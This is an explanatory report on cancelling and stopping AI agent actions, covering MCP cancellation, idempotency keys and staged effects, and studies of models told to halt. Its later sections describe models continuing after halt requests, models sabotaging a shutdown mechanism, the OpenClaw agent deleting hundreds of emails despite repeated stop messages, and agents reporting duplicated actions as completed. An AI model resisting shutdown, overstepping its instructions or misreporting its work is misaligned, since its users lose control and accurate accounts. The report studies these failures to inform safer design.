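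To find forgotten tools, Khan offers a program that searches the code for direct calls to known tools, though it can miss calls that the code assembles while running. A stronger protection uses the Linux kernel to block a tool's process from every network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then fails with a network error the first time it tries to act, which is much easier to notice than a refund issued after a stop. Further kernel restrictions cover files and communication between programs on the same computer.

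A company that adopts the network restriction needs a trusted program to forward refund requests to the payment company after the gate releases them, because the tool can reach only the gate. That program also has to check that each request it forwards is the one the gate approved. Otherwise, a tool could ask permission for a $40 refund and send one for $400.

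## Cancelling a tool that runs on another machine: the Model Context Protocol

When a tool runs on another company's server, the harness can't kill the tool's process and can only send a message asking the server to stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for calling such tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software libraries.

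A harness that uses MCP contains a client, and the program that offers the tools is an MCP server. The client and server can communicate over stdio or Streamable HTTP. With stdio, the harness starts the server on the same computer, and they exchange messages through the server's standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the server can be anywhere on the network and can hold a response stream open until the tool's result is ready.

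If the $40 refund tool is a remote MCP tool, the harness sends the call to the MCP server at 3.7 s, and that server sends the request to the payment company. A stop message from the harness reaches only the MCP server.

### The cancellation notice

The latest version of the specification is 2026-07-28, named after its release date. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), only the client can cancel a tool call. Over stdio, it sends a notice like this one:

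```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/cancelled",
  "params": {
    "requestId": "31",
    "reason": "The person pressed Stop"
  }
}
```

The reason is optional. The request id identifies a message between the client and the server, so it differs from the call id the model wrote, and the harness has to record that request 31 carried `call_7`. Over HTTP, the client closes the response stream instead of sending a notice, and the server must treat that as a cancellation.

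A server that receives a cancellation should stop the work, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. It doesn't have to report why, because the notice is "fire and forget" and has no acknowledgement.

The server may also send its response before the notice reaches it. For example, the harness might send the notice at 4.85 s, just after the server has sent the refund's result. The specification requires both sides to handle this gracefully, and recommends that the client ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled. That is sensible for a web search, but for a refund the harness should keep the late response as evidence of what happened. It can't do this over HTTP, because the client has already closed the stream.

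The server may also withhold that evidence. The Ruby edition of Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* explains that the official Ruby library never forcibly stops a tool's code. It gives the tool a signal to check, and if the tool returns after the cancellation, the library suppresses the response. A refund tool that never checks the signal would therefore pay the customer at 4.2 s, and the library would discard its confirmation.

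After a stop at 4.0 s, the client normally receives nothing, whether the payment request got lost, the refund went through, or the MCP server ignored the cancellation. The specification recommends that applications show when someone has requested a cancellation, and that status is accurate in all three cases.

The specification recommends a time limit for every request, after which the client should cancel the request and stop waiting. A client may restart the clock when the server reports progress, but it should still enforce a maximum total wait.

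### What changed in 2026

The previous version of the protocol, from November 2025, let either side send a cancellation (Model Context Protocol, *Cancellation*, 2025 edition). A server may now send one only to end a subscription, which is a stream of notices about changes such as new tools.

The larger change is that MCP is now stateless. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request carries everything a server needs to handle it, so any copy of a server can answer any request. MCP no longer uses sessions or opening handshakes.

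This simplifies large services, but it makes a dropped connection more dangerous. Clients can no longer resume a broken response stream, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026). When a stream breaks, the result is lost, and the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new id.

If the connection drops at 4.0 s, the server must treat that as a cancellation, but the payment request has already left and the refund goes through at 4.2 s. If the client then repeats the call, it triggers a second refund. The repeated call has a new request id, so the server can't recognise it as a repeat, and the customer receives $80 although nobody pressed Stop. The rule presumably describes how to repeat a call and doesn't require clients to repeat every payment, but a library could easily repeat them automatically. In Li's simulated services, every action happened exactly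 once in 72% of episodes without automatic client retries and in 50% with them.

A tool can now also ask the user a question by ending the request early. The server returns the question, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A tool that makes a payment before asking could pay again on the second call, as could a LangGraph node that pauses, so the question should come first.

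### Cancelling a long-running task

Some tools take minutes or hours, too long to hold a connection open. For these, a server can return a task, an id that the client uses to check on the work later. If the client supports tasks, the server decides for each call whether to create one. Tasks were an experimental part of MCP in 2025 and became an official extension in 2026.

To stop a task, the client sends a `tasks/cancel` request with the task's id instead of the ordinary cancellation notice. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop the work. The status may stay at `working` after the acknowledgement, and the task may still finish normally.

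In the 2025 design, the reply to a cancel request included the task's current state. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) reduces the reply to an acknowledgement, because a separate worker often decides whether and when to stop, and the state would usually match what the next status check would show. The acknowledgement alone is less misleading, since a client can't mistake it for proof that the work has ended.

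A task can end in three ways:

| Final status | Meaning | What it shows about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| `completed` | The tool returned a result, which may itself report an error | Whatever the result reports |
| `failed` | A protocol error ended the request | Nothing certain |
| `cancelled` | The request ended before completion because of a cancellation | Nothing certain |

In the last row, at 4.5 s, the customer has the money but the tool hasn't returned, so the server can correctly mark the task as `cancelled` even though the refund went through.

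The specification allows a client to delete all its data on a task as soon as it has sent the cancel request. That is fine if the task was producing a report that nobody wants any more, but if it was issuing a refund, the harness should keep the task's id and continue checking its status, because the task may still end as `completed` with a confirmation. The harness should check promptly, since a server may delete a task after a set time, which is one minute in some of the official examples.

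A server may also create a task and lose the connection before the client receives the task's id. The client then has no standard way to find the task, because the 2026 version removed the request for listing tasks. It did so because many servers can't reliably match tasks to clients.

### Gemini Live sends the notice in the other direction

In a voice conversation, the person may start talking while a tool is running. Google's Gemini Live API then sends a `toolCallCancellation` notice to the client, the program that runs the tools. The notice lists the ids of calls that "should not have been executed and should be cancelled". Google says the client may attempt to undo any side effects of those calls.

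Google's documentation goes further than MCP's cancellation pages, which contain no advice about effects that have already happened. But following Google's advice automatically would be risky, because any speech interrupts the model's reply by default. A customer who asks "How long will that take?" at 4.5 s may trigger the notice while still wanting the refund, which the harness would then reverse.

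The harness must also keep its own record. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference*, the server discards pending function calls after an interruption, and the session history keeps only what the server had already sent to the client. Neither page specifies whether the model will accept a result for a discarded call. If the refund went through, the harness can report it by adding a text message to the conversation, but the message will interrupt whatever the model is generating.

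A lost connection causes a similar problem. A Gemini Live session can't be saved while the model is waiting for a function. Resuming from an earlier point loses some data, so the resumed conversation might contain no record of the refund.

### Four wrong guesses

Neither MCP's notice nor Google's can settle an unknown outcome, because both carry only a request to stop, with no information about what the payment company did. The harness still has to do something next. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways in which an agent's effects can end up inconsistent with its task. It separates the record of what happened in the world from the record of what the harness has observed. Only the harness's record can list a refund as "unknown", since the refund either happened or didn't.

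Their first four patterns fit the refund closely. Suppose the run stops at 4.0 s and the harness doesn't know whether the payment request arrived:

| What the harness does next | If the refund went through | If it never did |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the refund again | The customer receives $80 | The customer receives $40 |
| Assumes the refund succeeded | The customer has $40 | The customer gets an email but no money |
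| Reverses the refund by charging $40 | The customer is back where they started | The customer loses $40 of their own |
| Abandons the task and does nothing | The customer keeps $40 after an abandoned task | There is nothing to undo |

Each choice is right in only one of the two columns. Waiting avoids all four mistakes but leaves the task unfinished. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that no harness can both finish the task and rule out these mistakes unless the tool gives it some way to establish the outcome. They leave the formal proof to future work, although Li has proved the part about resending a request.

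They count the third row as a fault even when the refund went through and the reversal was correct, because the harness charged the customer without confirming the refund. If the refund had failed, the same procedure would have charged the customer wrongly.

### Idempotency keys against paying twice

Li proves that keys can solve the first problem completely if the service acts on each key at most once and returns the original outcome when a key repeats. The harness can then resend the request with the same key until it receives an answer, which confirms that the request got through, without the risk of it taking effect more than once.

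*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) shows how a service can meet these conditions. It describes a program that makes changes on behalf of agents and saves each request's id in the same database transaction as the effect, so that either both exist or neither does. If a second request with the same id arrives while the first is still running, the second waits. If the first succeeds, the second receives the first one's receipt. If the first fails, its id disappears from the database and the second can go ahead. The program refuses a request that reuses an id with different content, such as a $400 refund sent under the id of a $40 one.

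*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives this formula for building a key:

```text
k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)
```

The last part of the key is a block of time, which lets the agent deliberately issue an identical refund later. But if the harness recomputes the key for each attempt, the block can change in between. With ten-minute blocks, a refund sent at 10:09:58 and repeated at 10:10:03 would have different keys, and the customer would be paid twice. Saving the key before the first attempt, as LangChain advises, avoids this.

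The first attempt needs a key too, because the network may deliver a request twice even if nothing retries it. In Li's tests of this fault, the strongest models duplicated the action in 74% of episodes. The model receives an ordinary success response, with no sign of the duplicate. Across all of Li's tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an effect. When every service accepted keys and the harness attached them automatically, every effect occurred exactly once in 99% of episodes.

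MCP has no field for such a key, so a tool can accept one only as an ordinary argument that each server's developer has to add.

Even with a key, resending the request after a Stop is a risky way to learn the outcome. If the first request was lost, the second one issues the refund, which the person may have pressed Stop to prevent.

### Outcome queries against a missing refund

If the harness assumes success and sends the confirmation email, the customer may wait for money that never comes. The harness should check the status of that specific request with the payment company before telling anyone that the refund is done. Unlike repeating the request with an idempotency key, this check can't issue a refund the person no longer wants.

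The query must be able to confirm that the action did not happen and will not happen later. "Request 31 failed and will not run" confirms this if it comes from the system that would make the payment. "No refund found" does not, because the refund may be pending or not yet visible, as Liu and colleagues also point out. *When AI Agents Commit* applies the same rule and never treats a missing receipt as proof that nothing happened.

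*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* accepts checking as a fallback for services without keys, and describes the remaining risk as a small window for duplicates. That window is as long as the longest delay. In one of Li's tests, requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to take effect, with a median of about nine minutes. Even waiting an hour per episode before checking gave worse results than using keys.

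An MCP task provides part of this remedy because the client can check the task's status. This check works only if the client received the task's id and the tool reports what the payment company did.

### Compensation that checks first

Compensation means undoing one effect with another, such as charging the customer $40 to reverse a refund. The danger is reversing a refund that never happened, which the harness can't rule out because it doesn't have the refund's outcome.

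Trofimov and Novikov propose letting the tool decide whether to undo the action. The harness sends "reverse the refund made under this key, if there is one" instead of "charge this customer $40". The payment company looks for the refund and charges the customer only if it finds one. The harness can therefore send the request safely while the refund's outcome is still unknown.

It follows from Li's work on late requests that a reversal can fail if it arrives before the refund request. If the reversal arrives at 4.1 s, the payment company finds no refund and does nothing, and the refund then goes through at 4.2 s. To prevent this, the service would also have to mark the key as cancelled, so that it refuses the original request when it arrives.

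Even a correct reversal may not undo what other people have already done in response to the original action. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws. Similarly, a customer who read that $40 was on its way may already have spent the money.

### Staged effects against leftovers

The fourth pattern can occur even when the harness has an accurate record of what happened. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but their €1,600 total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but can't cancel the flight, because the ticket is non-refundable.

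Staging avoids this by splitting an action into a provisional step and a final one. The agent could place holds on the flight and the hotel, then pay only if the total is within the budget. If a service doesn't offer holds, the agent can use a price quote or a dry run to add up the prices before buying anything.

In the refund example, the payment company might create a pending refund at 4.2 s, which lapses after ten minutes unless the harness confirms it. If the person presses Stop at 4.5 s, the harness doesn't confirm the refund, and it lapses without needing a reversal. This is the only one of the four remedies that gives the person time to change their mind after the tool has acted.

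The confirmation can get lost too, so it needs its own key. Several staged effects can't take effect as one unit unless all the services cooperate. If the harness crashes after confirming the flight and before confirming the hotel, the traveller has a flight but no confirmed hotel. Some actions have no provisional form. For example, an agent negotiating a price can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer.

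### What 98,291 public tools declare

A harness can use these remedies automatically only if it knows which ones a tool supports. MCP lets servers attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same arguments is safe.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside systems or people.

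To count how servers use them, Trofimov and Novikov copied the official MCP registry on July 27, 2026. It listed 18,688 distinct servers. They skipped the half or so that had no remote address, because testing those would have meant running unknown software. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234 but did not call any tools. Of these servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools, and nearly all the rest failed to connect.

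A single publisher, Pipeworx, accounted for 45% of them and set all four hints on every tool, so the totals look quite different without it:

| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructive hint, yes or no, on a tool that isn't read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

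The second column is a better guide to the tools a harness will meet from other publishers, and almost half the tools in that column declare nothing. According to a post on the hints by Model Context Protocol (2026), a client should assume by default that an unlabelled tool can change things, may be destructive, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside systems. However, clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults, according to the same post.

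Better labelling would not solve the problem. `idempotentHint` can indicate that repeating a call is safe, but it doesn't provide an idempotency key or name the argument that holds one. No hint identifies a way to look up a call's outcome, a tool that reverses its effect, or a provisional version of the action. Trofimov and Novikov find that the four hints cannot fully express any of the capabilities needed to exclude their eight patterns.

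The hints may also be false. A server can label a tool read-only when it deletes files, so clients must treat a hint as untrusted unless they already trust the server. The post on hints argues that any label that is useful only if it is true is really a contract, and belongs in the software that enforces the rules. That is a reasonable objection to adding a fifth hint called "reversible". It also means the contracts Trofimov and Novikov want would need a new place in MCP.

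Li's simulated services are one example of what such a contract could contain. Alongside MCP-style hints, each tool listed the arguments that identify an intended action, the function that checks its result, the delay before that result becomes visible, and the action that reverses it. Only the harness could read this information.

The census left out servers that run on the user's own computer, and almost half of the remote ones it tried didn't connect. It gave every tool the same weight, regardless of how much it was used. It also recorded only what tools declare. A refund tool may reject duplicates without declaring that it does, and a harness that reads only the hints can't detect this.

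### Systems that stage or compensate

Several research systems add some of these remedies around existing tools. Trofimov and Novikov compared six, relying on each system's own description and not on tests, and Li describes another, AgentRewind. Five of the seven bear directly on the refund:

| System | What it does | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | Holds effects back and tracks which ones depend on provisional work | Assumes idempotent tools with known outcomes; no exactly-once guarantee after a crash; can't release several effects as one unit |
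| Cordon | Holds effects back within a task | Relies on idempotent tools; covers one task at a time |
| RAC | Reverses completed steps after a failure | Doesn't hold effects back or prevent duplicates |
| ACRFence | Aims to prevent repeated effects after an agent returns to a checkpoint | A proposal without an implementation |
| AgentRewind | Returns the agent's context and files to an earlier point | Treats outside calls as irreversible and replays their results from a log |

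Atomix covers the most cases, but neither it nor Cordon can find out what happened to a refund if the payment company offers no key and no way to check. The systems also need information about each tool, such as which argument holds the key or which call reverses the effect. A developer who connects an agent to a new MCP server has to write this by hand, and a mistake can cause the error the system is meant to prevent.

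## Models told to stop or change course in mid-task

A Stop button triggers code in the harness that, if it works, ends the run regardless of what the model would have done next. When a person types "stop" into the chat, the harness may simply add the message to the transcript. In that case, the run continues unless the model responds by ending it.

A written instruction to stop can also arrive too late, even if the model would always follow it. The model normally sees new text only when the harness sends its next request, which happens at 5.0 s in the refund example. If the person types "don't issue the refund" at 3.3 s, the model reads the message 0.8 s after the payment service has paid the customer, but it can still skip the email.

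### A server that asks the agent to halt

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often models obey written requests to stop. The experiments used the Recuse Signal, a standard line of text that a server can show to automated visitors, similar to the `robots.txt` file that websites use to ask crawlers to stay away. The signal itself cannot block an agent. Its `deny` form is a request not to start, and its `halt` form is a request for an agent that is already working to issue no more commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator.

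The agent's task was a harmless health check. It logged in to a server, looked up the disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and wrote a summary. After its first or second command, the test either added the halt to the command's output or inserted the same text into the conversation as a message. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini took part:

| Where the halt appeared | Runs that stopped | Runs that acknowledged the halt |
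|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| In the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The agents ran about 2.5 more commands after the halt, which was essentially the rest of the task. In all 20 control runs, which had no halt, they completed the task. When the halt was in the conversation, they tended to finish the check, write the summary and only then mention the request to stop, sometimes apologizing.

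The behavior in the first row is not clearly a fault, because a model that obeyed every instruction in a tool's output would be easy to hijack. The second row is more worrying, because the models noticed the request and continued anyway.

Munirathinam suggests that the agents were wrapping up rather than defying the halt. That is a reasonable description when only two harmless look-ups were left. But the notice explicitly told the agents to issue no further commands, and the same habit would be harmful if the two remaining commands deleted a folder and published the code.

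On the same server, with the halt in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Gemini completed the task in all 10 runs that had no halt instruction, so it was not simply finishing early in the others. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true stopping rate could be anywhere between 56% and 94%, but the gap between the two models is far too large to be chance.

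Munirathinam concludes that a request works less well in the middle of a task than at the start. This is true of GPT-4o-mini, which withdrew in all 20 runs when it received a `deny` notice on connecting. But Gemini withdrew more often in the middle (16 of 20 runs) than at the start (11 of 20). The two tests also used different tasks. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the timing of the request.

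Munirathinam cites an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues (2025) warned models partway through a task that their environment was about to shut down. Despite instructions to allow the shutdown, several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the task, in up to 97% of runs for one combination of model and instructions.

### When the harness ends the loop

In a further experiment, Munirathinam moved the decision from the model to the harness. The harness searched every tool result for the halt line and ended the agent loop as soon as it found one, so the model never received another request. Six models worked on a simulated task, with 20 runs each under this arrangement and 20 in which the model could decide for itself:

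| Who acts on the halt | Runs that stopped | Tool calls after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | 120 of 120 | 0 |
| The model | 28 of 120 | 195 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accounts for 20 of the 28 stops in the second row, and the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100 runs. The perfect score in the first row shows that the code worked with real models, including when they made several calls at once. As Munirathinam acknowledges, it isn't a finding about model behaviour, because a model can't continue once the loop has ended.

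Most of these models are old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 5, stopped by itself in at most 5 of 20 runs, and the experiments included no models from OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-6 generations. Current models may do much better or worse. A developer who wants to rely on a written halt would have to measure it for each model, and again whenever the model changes.

The harness method has weaknesses too. It acts only when a tool result arrives, so it can't interrupt a long command, which the harness has to end separately. It also accepts any text in the right format, so someone could stop an agent by putting the halt line on a web page, and an agent asked to read the Recuse specification would probably stop at the first example. The halt check caused no false stops in the 60 runs without a halt, but ordinary command output rarely contains such a line. When the request comes from the agent's own user, the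 harness can avoid false stops by responding to the button press instead of searching text.

### The inbox that OpenClaw kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried to stop an AI agent by typing messages to it. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email, calendar and other accounts. It ran on a Mac mini, and Yue gave it instructions from her phone. Ahmed (2026) reported the case for Fortune in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

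Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which included a comment about looping until everything old was gone.

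Yue finally ran to the Mac mini and killed all the relevant processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. By then the OpenClaw agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

The instruction to wait was only text in the transcript. According to Yue, the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter version to make room, and the shorter version left out the instruction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox that was too small to trigger compaction.

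That explanation is plausible, but it is Yue's own, and she said one part still puzzled her. She had already removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. An approval requirement in the harness's code would have applied either way, because compaction can't delete it and a model can't overlook it.

The published accounts don't establish whether the model processed the three messages and continued anyway, or whether the messages stayed in a queue while it worked. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would obey an instruction to stop. It is much better evidence about the design, because the chat Yue used for urgent requests didn't show her whether they had taken effect.

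A plain "stop" might have worked. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw's code recognises the word on its own, but she had added other words each time. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) expanded the list of phrases that trigger an abort in a test version, adding "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" and allowing exclamation marks. All three of Yue's messages are now on the list.

A stop phrase still has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so it would presumably go to the model as an ordinary instruction. A longer list makes a match more likely, but someone whose email is being deleted shouldn't have to guess the right wording. A visible Stop button on the phone would be safer.

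After the incident, the agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that this file survives compaction. The new rule therefore won't be lost the way the first instruction was, but it still works only if the model follows it.

### How OpenClaw now handles a message during a run

By default, OpenClaw now tries to pass a new message to the agent while it is working, which it calls steering. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains when the message reaches the model:

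| What the agent is doing | What happens to its tool calls |
|---|---|
| About to start the first call in a reply | The call starts anyway |
| Running calls one after another | The current call finishes, and OpenClaw skips the rest |
| Running several calls in parallel | All of them finish |

The model then receives the message before it generates its next step. Each skipped tool call gets a placeholder result that marks it as not run.

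In the refund example, the first row means that saying "don't issue the refund" at 3.3 s would not stop the refund tool from starting. The third row means that if the agent has started five parallel calls to delete five folders, steering can't save any of them.

A person in a hurry can click "Send now", which interrupts the running tools and delivers the message without ending the run, but only for tools that can stop safely. They can also use the `/stop` command to abort the run. OpenClaw warns that asking the agent in ordinary language to stop doesn't confirm that it has stopped, whereas a stop command takes a separate route and reports the outcome.

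According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), people using supported OpenAI connections can correct GPT-6 Astra's work before it finishes a reply. The correction reaches the model sooner, but the model still has to act on it.

### Changing the task halfway through

A person may also interrupt because the request was incomplete or wrong. The agent then has to continue towards a different goal, starting from the state its earlier actions left behind. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents InterruptBench, a test of how well agents do this.

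The test uses 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a content management system and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 split each task into an opening request and a later message, and the team checked the results by hand. An *addition* supplies a missing detail, a *revision* corrects a mistake, and a *retraction* removes a detail from the original request.

The team first ran the agent on the opening request alone to count its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the new message and let the agent continue. The websites stayed as the agent had left them.

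Here are the results for additions, as the number of tasks solved out of 165:

| Model | Without the new message | With the new message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 |

Even the best model failed almost half the tasks. But the table doesn't show how much of this was due to the interruption, because the runs in the first column never received the missing detail. Measuring the interruption's effect would require runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start. Web tasks are hard, and agents in those runs might have failed many of the same ones.

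The models that adapted usually did so quickly. Success rates rose for about 10 actions after the message and then levelled off. For revisions, most models almost never succeeded unless they received the correction, and Opus's success rate exceeded 50% when it did. Retractions made less difference, since agents could often reach the right answer without being told to drop the extra detail.

In a typical failure, the agent does not fully update information it has already entered. In one map task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum. In the failed run, the agent did not fully replace the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the map recalculate the route before answering.

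The same mistake does more harm when the agent has already made a payment based on the old information. Suppose the person in the refund example writes "make that $30" at 4.5 s. An agent that only updates its plan could issue a new $30 refund, leaving the customer with $70. The agent needs to find out that it has already refunded $40 and ask what to do about the extra $10.

InterruptBench includes no messages that invalidate the progress an agent has made, and no requests to stop or undo an action. Good results on it would not show that users can safely redirect a model after it has changed something important.

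Zou and colleagues also tested up to three messages in one run. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no messages to 42% with three, largely because each message contained information the task needed. DeepSeek's rate fell from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three, which they interpret as later updates interfering with earlier ones. That drop is one task out of 165, too small to support their explanation.

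Interrupted models wrote more but took about the same number of actions. With additions, Haiku's average output rose from about 3,900 tokens to 5,600. More than 90% of the increase came from tasks it failed both with and without the message. A harness could limit this waste by checking in with the person if the agent has made no progress about ten actions after a change.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

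An interruption can also come before the model has taken any action, while it is still working out its answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied this with mathematics and programming problems. They let a model complete its reasoning once, then cut the reasoning off at points between 10% and 90% of its length and inserted an interruption:

| Interruption | What the team inserted | Typical error |
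|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | A marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer | *Reasoning leakage*: the model continues to reason inside its answer |
| Speed-up | A request to answer faster | *Panic*: the model abandons its reasoning almost at once and answers wrongly |
| Update | A correction to the problem | *Self-doubt*: the model questions the correction and keeps working on the original problem |

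The main results come from three open-weight models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, which the team could run on its own computers. Commercial APIs did not let outsiders insert text into a model's unfinished reasoning.

After a hard stop, answers were generally more accurate the later the stop came, so the unfinished reasoning was useful. However, stopping early on a hard problem sometimes made the answer ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, the models often continued their reasoning in code comments. A person who presses "answer now" may therefore still wait a long time, even though the product shows that the reasoning has ended.

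Asking models to hurry did little harm on easy problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30% on harder ones. Most of that drop came from what Wu and colleagues call "panic", when a model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining tokens. This suggests that telling an agent to hurry can be worse than giving it a firm time limit, since it may abandon work it had time to finish.

Updates caused the largest losses, up to 60% when they came late. In one programming problem, a jury awards scores from 0 to *y*, and the update corrects the lower limit to 1. The model's reasoning acknowledged the correction, compared it with the original wording and then went back and forth over which was right, although the initial instructions had said to expect updates from the user. A GPT-5 classifier, whose labels the team spot-checked, attributed roughly 80% of the errors after updates at the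 30% cut-off to this kind of self-doubt. GPT-OSS rarely had this problem.

To reduce these losses, the team added a short text after the update, written in the model's voice, confirming that the update came from the user. This removed the losses on the two easier mathematics sets and reduced them on the harder problems. A paraphrase of the text worked about equally well. Increasing model size helped only up to a point. The 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 both responded well to updates, while the 1.7-billion version struggled even with simple problems.

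A harness that uses this remedy has to verify who wrote the update. If it adds the same confirmation to text from a web page or an email, it removes the suspicion that protects the model from hidden instructions. The harness can usually identify the person's messages, so it can reserve the confirmation for those.

Most harnesses can't edit a model's reasoning and would have to send the update as a new user message. When Wu and colleagues tried this, it worked slightly less well than an update with the confirmation, but better than one without it. With Claude's API, the harness also has to drop the unfinished reasoning block, so the model can't pick up where it left off and these results may not apply.

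If a model can continue after an update, it often needs less reasoning than if it starts again. On the programming problems, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning, even when the update came late, and its accuracy stayed about the same. Starting over at the 90% point would bring the total to about 190%. Qwen3 remained fragile on those problems even with the confirmation, so restarting a model like that may be worth the extra reasoning.
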